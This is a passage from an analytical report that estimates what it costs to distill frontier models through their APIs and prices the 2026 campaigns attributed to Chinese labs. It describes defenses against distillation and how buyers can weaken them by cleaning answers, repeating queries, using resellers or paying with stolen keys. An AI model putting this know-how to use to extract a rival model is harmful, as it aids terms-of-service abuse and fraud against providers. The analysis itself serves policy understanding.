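| Purpose | Output tokens | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Same, batch | Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon, batch | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow skill | 5–12 million | $200–480 | $100–240 | $50–120 | $3–7 |
| General reasoning | 4 billion | $160,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $2,300 |
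| Broad agent training | 20–100 billion | $0.8–4 million | $0.4–2 million | $0.2–1 million | $11,000–57,000 |

A student could afford the narrow set, and a small start-up could afford the general reasoning set. The broad agent set would cost at most a few million dollars, even with the most expensive teachers. But these totals include no waste and are based on answers that are short by current standards. The next table starts from the general reasoning set at the top batch price and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

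| Assumption changed | Bill for 800,000 kept examples |
|---|---|
| None (all usable, 5,000 tokens, $20 per million) | $80,000 |
| Usable share of 70% | $114,000 |
| Usable share of 48% | $167,000 |
| One answer in 59 kept | $4.7 million |
| 11,600 tokens per answer | $186,000 |
| 25,000 tokens per answer | $400,000 |
| No batch discount | $160,000 |
| Kimi K3 as teacher, batch | $36,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol as teacher, batch | $20,000 |
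| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as teacher, off-peak | $2,300 |
| 48% usable, 25,000 tokens and no discount | $1.7 million |

The bill depends most on the choice of teacher model and the share of its answers that are kept. Keeping one answer in 59, as the s1 project did with its samples, costs little for a thousand examples but millions for 800,000, so at that scale screening the questions first saves money. A lower price per token doesn't always reduce the bill, since a model at half the price saves nothing if its answers are twice as long.

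The questions can cost more than the answers. If the company collects 16 answers to each question, as Guha and colleagues did, it needs 50,000 questions to get 800,000 answers, and the $80,000 token bill is $1.60 per question. Questions from public forums and textbooks may cost less than that. Screening 3 million of them with Claude Haiku 5.5, with 100 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, would cost less than $800 at batch prices. If the company instead pays specialists an assumed $20 for each new question, it spends $1 million on questions and $80,000 on answers.

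### Why an agent session costs more than its output

At each step of an agent session, the customer's software runs the model's command and sends the result back in a new request. Each request must also include the task, the instructions and everything that has happened so far, because the model needs all of it to choose the next command. The customer therefore pays for the earlier text again at every step. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot.

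If a session begins with $C$ tokens, grows by $g$ tokens at each step and lasts $n$ steps, the total input is

$$nC + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Output grows only in proportion to $n$, so nearly all the billed tokens in a long session are input.

A 50-step session with Fable 5.2 could plausibly start with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task, since Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600. We assume that at each step the model writes 500 tokens and the computer returns 1,500, which is less than the 2,500 Anthropic gives for an average web page. The context then grows by 2,000 tokens a step. Over the session, the customer sends 2.95 million tokens and receives 25,000.

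Caching cuts this bill sharply. The provider stores the text it has already processed, charging a little extra the first time and a low price each time the same text is sent again. For Fable 5.2, storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20. In this example, every step arrives before the stored text expires.

| Tokens | Price per million | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
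|---|---|---|---|
| 2,950,000 input, all at full price | $8 | $23.60 | – |
| 108,000 new input, stored | $10 | – | $1.08 |
| 2,842,000 repeated input, read from the cache | $0.20 | – | $0.57 |
| 25,000 output | $40 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total** | | **$24.60** | **$2.65** |

Without caching, input makes up 96% of the cost. Caching cuts the session's cost to about a ninth, and input still makes up 62% of it. Extending the session to 100 steps raises the bill to $89.20 without caching and $6.22 with it.

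The same 50 steps with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $3.22, since OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input. Anthropic charges a fortieth of the input price for cached text on Fable 5.2, but a tenth on most of its models. At a tenth, cache reads would cost $2.27, more than half of the total. DeepSeek (2026) likewise wrote that cache reads often account for a large share of what agents cost.

The cost of a session depends heavily on its mix of input and output tokens. Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session with Opus 5.5 assumes 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, a ratio of only about three to one. The input costs $0.20, the output $0.30 and the running time $0.08, for a total of $0.58. Caching reduces this only to $0.43. A session with few steps and long answers costs much the same as ordinary questions, but repeated input makes up most of the cost when there are dozens of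 steps and the computer returns a lot of text.

The batch discount doesn't fit agent work well, because the model needs the result of each command before it can generate the next. Anthropic excludes the agent sessions it hosts from the discount, on the grounds that they are interactive. An imitator should therefore set $d$ to zero for agents and rely on caching.

These sums allow a better estimate of what agent training sets cost. Raoof and colleagues published traces that average 14,700 tokens. Suppose a trace of that length starts with 2,700 tokens and grows by 600 at each of 20 steps, and the teacher writes 200 of each 600. Collecting it from Fable 5.2 would cost $0.33 with caching and $1.50 without. If every session were usable, a set of 100,000 traces would cost $33,000 with caching and $150,000 without.

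With caching, the short and long sessions both cost $23 to $24 per million tokens of finished trace. At about $24, the broad agent set of 20 to 100 billion tokens would cost $0.5 million to $2.4 million. That is slightly above the batch estimate in the earlier table, even though most of the text in these traces comes from the computer. Without caching, the same set would cost $4.5 million to $22 million if it were made from 50-step sessions. Keeping only half the sessions would double any of these figures.

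### Reinforcement learning with a rival's model

In supervised fine-tuning, a company buys each answer once and can train on it as often as it likes. In reinforcement learning, the company's model produces new attempts throughout training. If the rival's model has to grade or guide each attempt, the company has to pay each time.

Lambert argues that Chinese labs aren't using Fable or the other strongest models as teachers in this way, partly because they "cant afford to". He also expects little benefit, because models are unreliable at grading attempts during reinforcement learning. He gives no cost figures, so the calculation below relies on assumptions.

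Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates to the student. For each update, the student attempts 500 tasks 16 times each, for a total of 8 million attempts. The table uses Fable 5.2's standard prices because waiting hours for each set of grades would leave expensive computers idle.

| What the teacher does | Tokens read and written per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
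| Grades a written answer | 10,000 and 500 | $0.10 | $0.8 million |
| Grades a finished agent session | 110,000 and 1,000 | $0.92 | $7.4 million |
| Guides all 50 steps of a session, with caching | 2.95 million and 25,000 | $2.65 | $21 million |
| Guides all 50 steps, without caching | 2.95 million and 25,000 | $24.60 | $197 million |

The guidance rows assume that, as in the session above, the context grows by 2,000 tokens a step, including 500 tokens of advice from the teacher.

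On these assumptions, Lambert's claim is too strong for grading written answers, because a company that can pay for large-scale reinforcement learning can probably find another $0.8 million. But guiding an agent at every step costs $21 million per run, about 265 times as much as the general reasoning set at batch prices. Four full-size trial runs before the final one would take the total past $100 million.

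The bill depends heavily on the number of attempts. Raoof and colleagues trained a small student model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. If a laboratory made 16 attempts at each of that many tasks, or 80,000 in total, step-by-step guidance from Fable 5.2 would cost $212,000, which is affordable for an experiment. If a frontier run made 80 million attempts, even grading written answers would cost $8 million, and guiding agents step by step would cost $212 million.

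A laboratory can avoid most of this cost by not using the strongest model. Tests can check code and many mathematical answers without a teacher model. For tasks that need a judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could grade the 8 million written answers for about $14,000 at off-peak prices, although it might judge less well than Fable 5.2.

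## How hidden reasoning and altered answers raise the cost of a usable example

With most of the leading closed models, the buyer can't train on every output token it pays for, because the provider charges for all the reasoning but hides or summarizes it. The bills calculated so far don't account for this. A provider can also alter the text it does show so that a student model learns less from it. In both cases, the buyer pays about as much for each answer but gets less useful training data.

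### Paying for text that never arrives

Suppose a teacher model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. At the top batch price of $20 per million output tokens, the exchange costs 10 cents whether or not the customer sees the reasoning. If $h$ tokens are hidden, $v$ are visible and the list price is $p$, the price per visible token is

$$p\,\frac{h+v}{v}$$

In this example it is five times the list price, or $100 per million.

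Hidden reasoning raises the cost of a usable example by less when the provider returns a summary of it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning with its summaries, using the token counts that OpenAI reports for billing. The median summary had about 592 tokens, and the reasoning was typically about 4.2 times as long. At that ratio, 4,000 tokens of reasoning would have a summary of about 950 tokens. The table assumes that the provider doesn't charge for the summary.

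| What the customer receives | Tokens received | Cost of the exchange | Price per million tokens received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 5,000 | $0.10 | $20 |
| Summary and answer | 1,950 | $0.10 | $51 |
| Answer only | 1,000 | $0.10 | $100 |

The last column is easy to misread. A company that buys 800,000 of these answers still pays $80,000, but it receives 0.8 billion tokens instead of 4 billion. Buying five times as many answers would restore the token count but not the missing reasoning. The more useful number is $m$, the factor by which the number of examples must grow for the student to reach the same score. Since the price of an exchange hasn't changed, the token bill also grows by a factor of $m$, and multiplying by five as well would count the same loss twice.

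### What a student loses without the reasoning

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7B student on a 14B teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, once with the working included and once with only the final results. Without the working, the student's score on MATH500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its score on a test of short programming exercises didn't fall, probably because a program contains most of the working.

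The mathematics result overstates the effect of hiding reasoning in practice. A commercial model that hides its reasoning usually still writes out a short solution, whereas Jiang's student was trained on bare answers such as "42". Training on bare answers can also make a good student worse. Zhang and colleagues took the same model that Jiang used as a student and fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's answers without the reasoning traces. Its MATH500 score dropped from 71.2% to 61.0%. They suspect that the model's developer had optimized it for this test, which would give its score further to fall. A buyer that tested its student would stop after noticing the drop.

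Training on summaries may not help much. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, it scored 16.4% on MATH500. One summary they print lists the steps for solving a vector problem but shows none of the work.

Short but complete solutions are probably the closest match to what an API customer gets. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared them with long reasoning traces as training data, using an 8B Llama student and 7,500 mathematics questions. With long traces, the student passed 70% on MATH500 and was still improving at 3.5 billion tokens. With short solutions, it leveled off below 55%, and going from 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points. Different teachers wrote the two kinds of text, which may explain some of the gap. Later reinforcement learning added more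 than 3 points to students trained on long traces and almost nothing to those trained on short solutions.

For agents, the best evidence comes from a closed teacher model. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on websites and trained a 9B student model on 2,322 successful sessions. Gemini wrote some visible reasoning before each action, averaging about 1,000 characters.

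| Training data | Score on WebArena (381 web tasks) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Sessions with the visible reasoning | 41.5% |
| Same sessions, reasoning removed | 33.6% |
| Same sessions, each reasoning passage cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Same sessions, each reasoning passage cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
| Sessions from Gemini with a larger thinking budget | 24.4% |

Reasoning that broke off partway did more harm than no reasoning. In the last row, Gemini had more room to think, but its visible reasoning got no longer, and the student did worse than it would have with no training. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini did more of its thinking out of sight and showed a condensed version. They haven't confirmed this, and Gemini also completed fewer of the tasks in that setting. If they are right, a buyer can pay for extra thinking and get worse training data.

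### How many more examples would make up for it

Lù and Reddy also trained students on smaller sets, with the reasoning left in, which makes a rough estimate of $m$ possible. If removing the reasoning costs the student $\Delta$ points and each doubling of the data adds $g$ points, then

$$m = 2^{\Delta/g}$$

Scores rose from 32.0% with 285 sessions to 41.5% with 2,322, or 3.1 points per doubling. Removing the reasoning from the 2,322 sessions lowered the score by 7.9 points, to 33.6%. That loss equals about 2.5 doublings, so $m$ is about 6. The curve also gives a ratio of about 6, since about 380 sessions with reasoning would have been enough to reach 33.6%.

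This estimate of $m$ is imprecise. With 381 test tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 2.5 points, and changing the gap by that much would move $m$ to about 3 or 10, depending on the direction. The gains from adding data were also slowing. At the rate seen over the last increase in data, 1.9 points per doubling, $m$ would be 19.

In mathematics, a student trained without reasoning seems to gain less from each doubling of its training text than one trained with it, although the formula assumes they gain equally. Yeo and colleagues' student gained about 1.2 points per doubling from short solutions and was at least 15 points behind the one trained with reasoning. Closing that gap at the same rate would take 13 more doublings, or about 8,000 times as much text, and the student would probably stop improving long before then.

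| Skill | Score with full reasoning | Score without it | Estimate of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises (Jiang) | 91.5% | Slightly higher | 1 |
| Web tasks (Lù and Reddy) | 41.5% | 33.6% | About 6, plausibly 3 to 20 |
| Competition mathematics (Yeo and colleagues) | Over 70% | Under 55% | Thousands, so in effect no number |

All three studies used student models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger student model may be able to fill in more of the missing steps itself, which would lower $m$ for a company training a frontier model, but no one has published a test of this.

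### Queries and prompts have different prices

Buying six times as many examples can mean sending the same prompts six times as often or finding six times as many prompts. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a paper from ETH Zurich, treat these as separate limits. Their framework describes a buyer by three things:

- The query budget is the total number of requests it can send to the teacher.
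- The data budget is the number of distinct prompts it has.
- The interface profile covers what the provider lets customers send, what it does to an answer before returning it (such as summarizing the reasoning), and what it returns (text alone, or token probabilities too).

Earlier studies usually set the first two equal, with one query per prompt. But a buyer can order more queries at a published price, while good new prompts take work to produce. With $n_q$ queries at a price of $c_q$ each and $n_d$ prompts at $c_d$ each, the bill is

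$$n_q c_q + n_d c_d$$

Take the earlier case of 800,000 answers at 10 cents and 50,000 specialist-written prompts at an assumed $20.

| How the buyer gets six times as many examples | Answers | Prompts | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't (starting point) | $80,000 | $1 million | $1.08 million | – |
| More answers to the same prompts | $480,000 | $1 million | $1.48 million | 1.4 times |
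| New prompts in proportion | $480,000 | $6 million | $6.48 million | 6 times |

The third row is probably more accurate. Lù and Reddy's larger training sets had more tasks as well as more sessions, so their sixfold estimate applies to prompts too. Yeo and colleagues added only more answers to the same 7,500 questions, which may be one reason their student model gained so little from short solutions. If the prompts come free from public forums, the total is about $480,000 either way.

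### Altering the answers

Instead of withholding text, a provider can change it. Antidistillation sampling, which dates from 2025, does this while the teacher is writing. The provider uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much harm training on each possible next token $v$ would do, $\Delta(v)$, and adjusts the teacher's probabilities $p(v)$ accordingly:

$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

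When $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher model generates text normally. Raising $\lambda$ makes the teacher more likely to produce tokens that would mislead a student model, but also more likely to make mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy under this method and the teacher lost about 20%.

If a teacher model gives 20% fewer correct answers, customers who need correct answers pay about 25% more for each one ($1/0.8$), and many would switch to a competitor.

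Libon and colleagues found that the accuracy a student loses to antidistillation sampling shrinks when the buyer cleans the answers it has collected or pays for repeat queries. At mild settings, the loss almost disappears. At stronger settings, a buyer could recover most of the lost accuracy without sending more queries than ordinary customers, who also have to ask again when an answer is wrong. The provider therefore can't raise the imitator's costs much without raising everyone's. For a buyer who takes these steps, antidistillation sampling raises the token bill by a small multiple and adds nothing to the cost of prompts.

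Simpler alterations did little to hinder even a buyer who trained on the answers unchanged. When Jiang had another model paraphrase the answers as freely as it could, the student model's MATH500 score rose from 67.8% to 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its mathematics and coding scores changed by about 3% or less. A provider that gave wrong answers to 30% of requests would lose its customers well before it stopped an imitator.

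Rewriting the reasoning looks more promising. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from the traces and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that led to it. People who compared the versions mostly found them about equally informative, and the rewriting added about 4% to the computing. Yet a 32B student model trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% when trained on the originals, and a 14B student model scored 25.8% compared with 43.8%.

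More data didn't make up for the rewriting. A 7B student averaged 49.9% over four tests after training on 17,000 original traces and 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten ones. The two sets came from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that $m$ is above 6.7 for a buyer who uses the text unchanged. Libon and colleagues' criticism also applies here, because Ding and colleagues didn't test a buyer who tries to repair the traces. A provider that now shows only summaries would also give imitators more than they get today if it switched to rewritten traces.

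### A proven minimum, but only for scores

All these multipliers are measurements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, proved a lower bound, but for an interface that returns the model's numerical scores for each possible answer. The provider adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the scores. To compare models, Wang and colleagues divide this by $S^2$, where $S$ is the median gap between a model's two highest scores, and call the result $v$. A buyer who wants to reduce the error to some usable level $v_{use}$ must send the same input at least

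$$M \ge \frac{v}{v_{use}}$$

times. If the noise level is 0.5 and the buyer can tolerate 0.05, it needs at least ten queries where one would have done. The bound assumes fresh noise each time. A provider can also fix the noise for each input, and then repeating an identical query gains the buyer nothing.

Caliber has a commercial advantage over antidistillation sampling because the provider adds noise only for accounts it suspects. Other customers get unaltered scores, and a wrongly suspected customer gets worse service instead of a ban.

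But the bound only covers recovering one input's scores. A student model learns from many inputs at once and can pool what it learns. Wang and colleagues say a minimum for copying a whole model is still an open problem. The bound also doesn't apply to text, which is all that most API customers receive.

### What the multiplier does to the bill

For text, the best available figure is the roughly sixfold increase from web tasks, and a cautious upper value is twentyfold. The table applies these multipliers to the batch bill for the general reasoning set and the cached bill for the broad agent set, leaving out the cost of prompts.

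| Purpose | Full reasoning visible | $m = 6$ | $m = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | $80,000 | $480,000 | $1.6 million |
| Broad agent training | $0.5–2.4 million | $3–14 million | $10–48 million |

These cost increases would stop a student or a small start-up from copying a broad set of skills, but a large technology company could afford any of them.

Hidden reasoning is a stronger obstacle where extra examples stop helping, as seems to happen in hard mathematics. The buyer then has to develop the reasoning through its own reinforcement learning, which is much of the expense it hoped to avoid. The obstacle also depends on how well providers keep the reasoning hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some laboratories obtained part of Claude's hidden reasoning despite its defenses. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a buyer can acquire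 much of a model's reasoning ability without seeing its traces.

Hiding the reasoning also widens the price gap between closed and open-weight teachers. If $m$ is 6, the general reasoning set would cost about 200 times as much from Fable 5.2 as from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak, so the extra cost matters mainly for skills where closed models are still clearly ahead.

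## The size and likely cost of the campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published counts of the exchanges that it says Chinese companies collected from its Claude models. Multiplying a count by an assumed length and price gives a rough estimate of the cost. At list prices, the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, would have cost between $8 million and $46 million, though whoever ran it may have paid far less.

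### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic accused three laboratories in February and accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes the letter, which Reuters saw. A report in September covered seven companies and gave counts for five of them. Anthropic presents nearly all the exchange counts as minimums.

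| Published | Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million | (as above) |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million | (as above) |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
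| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | – |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These figures can't be added together. Both Alibaba counts cover 1 May to 5 June, so the 151 million probably includes much of the 28.8 million. It is also hard to attribute exchanges to a single company, because Anthropic found that some of the accounts it links to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but it uses only the February and June figures. It describes them as unverified allegations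 from the provider, covering different periods.

Daily rates are a better comparison than totals. DeepSeek's July total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months. DeepSeek's rate was 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot and 20,000 for Xiaomi.

The two Alibaba counts imply a sharp rise. Even if the September count includes the whole June count, 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, so this is possible only if traffic stayed fairly close to its peak for two months. Otherwise, Anthropic must have later found spring traffic that it had missed when it wrote to the senators.

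### Accusations from OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI told a US House select committee in February that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its models over the past year, CNN reported. Google also complained of coordinated campaigns that month, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

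In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) have taken billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. A billion output tokens cost $25,000 at $25 per million, so "billions of tokens" could mean a very small bill or a large one. Anthropic's count of exchanges for Alibaba alone would come to 1.5 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange.

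Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after both DeepSeek models first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

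The agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic, which published its report two days after the advisory, mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class. In that case, it says, Zhipu tried to use Fable but gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. If Moonshot did use Fable, it would have paid about twice as much per token as the estimates below assume, since they use Opus prices.

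### The replies, and what outsiders can't check

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). The Standard reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. Alibaba had also not answered Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself in September, and its report that month includes no replies from the companies.

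China's government has answered more fully. In July, its Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

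American companies do train on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But K2.5 is an open-weight model, and the ministry's point about common practice doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

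Chen and Li also object that the agencies gave no evidence. Anthropic has described its evidence in general terms but hasn't published the underlying records. In February, it said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and used the February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

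Outsiders therefore can't check the number of exchanges, or tell how long they were, what share became training data or what anyone paid. The count could be too high, because a reseller's accounts carry traffic from many customers, some of whom may have nothing to do with the accused company. It could also be too low, if Anthropic missed other accounts.

### The bill at list prices

For $E$ exchanges averaging $L$ tokens, of which a share $f$ is input, the bill is

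$$E \times L \times \big(f\,p_{in} + (1-f)\,p_{out}\big)$$

Anthropic says the campaigns it found after February targeted its Opus models. It charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, and the sums below apply those prices to every campaign. *So you want to steal a model?*, by a blogger known as zeetwii, gives the same output price for Opus 4.6. These prices could be too low for some of the traffic, because the agencies name Opus 4.1, which cost three times as much, among the models that several companies used.

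zeetwii estimated the cost of the February campaigns by multiplying 16 million exchanges by 8,000 tokens and charging them all as output, which gives $3.2 million. The 8,000 came from the top of a range found in a quick web search, and zeetwii considered the result an upper bound. The 10,000 to 25,000 tokens that Interconnects assumes would raise the bill. But charging all the tokens as output overstates it, because input is cheaper.

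Most of the tokens in coding and tool use, which Anthropic says were among the main targets, are input. Input makes up 77% of the tokens in Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session, priced earlier. If input makes up four fifths, the average price falls from $25 per million tokens to $9. At that price, and with Interconnects' range of lengths, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges from February would have cost $1.5 million to $3.7 million. zeetwii's figure falls inside that range because the two errors roughly cancel out.

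The next table applies both prices to each count, at 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Campaign | All output (25 cents per exchange) | Four fifths input (9 cents per exchange) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | $38,000 | $14,000 |
| Moonshot, February | $850,000 | $310,000 |
| MiniMax, February | $3.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba, June | $7.2 million | $2.6 million |
| Alibaba, September | $38 million | $14 million |
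| Moonshot, September | $5.8 million | $2.1 million |
| DeepSeek, September | $3.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Zhipu, September | $850,000 | $310,000 |
| Xiaomi, September | $100,000 | $36,000 |

Most of these sums are small for the companies. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million, according to a statement from its financial adviser, cited by Fortune. Its bill for May to July would be 1% to 3% of that revenue.

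The cost also depends on what counts as an exchange. Anthropic doesn't define the term, but it calls the same Xiaomi traffic "requests" in one place and "exchanges" in another. If an exchange is a single request, each step of an agent session counts as a separate exchange. In the 50-step session priced earlier, the average request contains 59,000 tokens of input, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply.

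At Opus prices, that session costs $2.72 with caching, or 5.4 cents a step. This assumes that storing text costs a quarter more than ordinary input, as it does for Fable 5.2, and that reading it back costs a tenth of the input price. Without caching, a step costs 31 cents. Here is what the different assumptions do to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges:

| Tokens per exchange | Cost per exchange | Total |
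|---|---|---|
| 500 output and 59,000 input, with caching | 5.4 cents | $8 million |
| 10,000, four fifths input | 9 cents | $14 million |
| 25,000, four fifths input | 22.5 cents | $34 million |
| 10,000, all output | 25 cents | $38 million |
| 500 output and 59,000 input, without caching | 31 cents | $46 million |

The amount of training data this traffic represents also depends on whether each exchange is a whole session or one step in a session. At 50 steps per session, 151 million exchanges would be only about 3 million sessions.

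The $14 million estimate is the most reasonable single figure because its mix of input and output is close to Anthropic's own example. The actual cost could plausibly be as little as a third of that or as much as three times it.

### Why the companies may have paid much less

Anthropic says the accused laboratories generally went through resellers, which can be much cheaper. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. Discounts of that size would reduce Alibaba's $14 million to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million.

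A reseller can charge so little because somebody else covers part of the cost. Uren's explanations include free credits for new accounts and flat-rate subscriptions shared among several users. Resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges to other buyers. Anthropic cites stolen payment cards and stolen API keys as well. When a reseller uses a stolen key, the provider still runs the model but bills the key's owner. The list-price estimate is therefore closer to the value of the service taken than to the amount paid for it.

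A company buying at Alibaba's alleged scale might get smaller discounts than these. Uren describes what users pay in a market that includes students and hobbyists. At a list price of 9 cents per exchange, 3 million exchanges a day would cost $270,000, and a reseller that relied on free credits and stolen keys would have to find that much new capacity every day.

The buyer may also not get the model it paid for. Uren reports that some resellers charge for a frontier model and pass the requests to a cheaper or open-weight one, but gives no figure for how often this happens. If $p$ is the list price, $d$ the discount and $s$ the share of answers that really come from the advertised model, then each genuine answer costs

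$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{s}$$

At a discount of 80%, with half the answers genuine, the buyer pays 40% of the list price for each genuine answer. If the buyer can tell which answers are genuine, it still pays less than list price for them as long as they make up more than one in five. But sorting also costs money, and a company that doesn't sort will train partly on answers from a model it could have run itself. That defeats the purpose of paying for Claude, although the student model may still turn out well, because weaker models are often good teachers.

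### Second-hand transcripts and customers' own requests

Some of the alleged data came from exchanges that other people had paid for. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from applications and routing services that logged the exchanges. Neither Anthropic nor Uren gives a price per transcript. It could be well below the cost of generating the same text, because the user has already paid for it and the vendor can sell each transcript many times. The buyer can't choose the questions, but it gets prompts from people doing real work, which are otherwise expensive to write.

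According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. If so, customers' fees would cover some or all of the cost of the data, and MiniMax could even profit.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot. At 9 cents each, they would have cost about $27,000 at list price. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

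The customers' payments would offset this bill. Kimi K3's input and output prices are both 60% of Opus's. A K3 customer's payment would therefore cover 60% of the list price of relaying the request to Opus, and Moonshot would profit if it bought Opus access from a reseller at a discount of more than 40%. Moonshot released K3 only in mid-July, so most of the alleged traffic must have involved older models, but the same calculation can be done with their prices.

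DeepSeek would recover much less. Fortune gives the price per million output tokens as $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $25 for Opus, so a customer's payment would cover about 3% of the output bill at list price, or 17% if a reseller gave an 80% discount. DeepSeek would pay the rest, but it would get the prompts for free and would not have to use its own computing to answer them.

Xiaomi's alleged method saved money only on obtaining prompts. Anthropic says that Xiaomi kept its users' conversations and coding sessions with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Running 400,000 exchanges through Claude would have cost about $36,000 at 9 cents each, while commissioning even 10,000 specialist prompts at the $20 each assumed earlier would have cost $200,000. Xiaomi also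 had to pay to run its own model for everyone who took part in the trial.

### Traffic that wasn't training data

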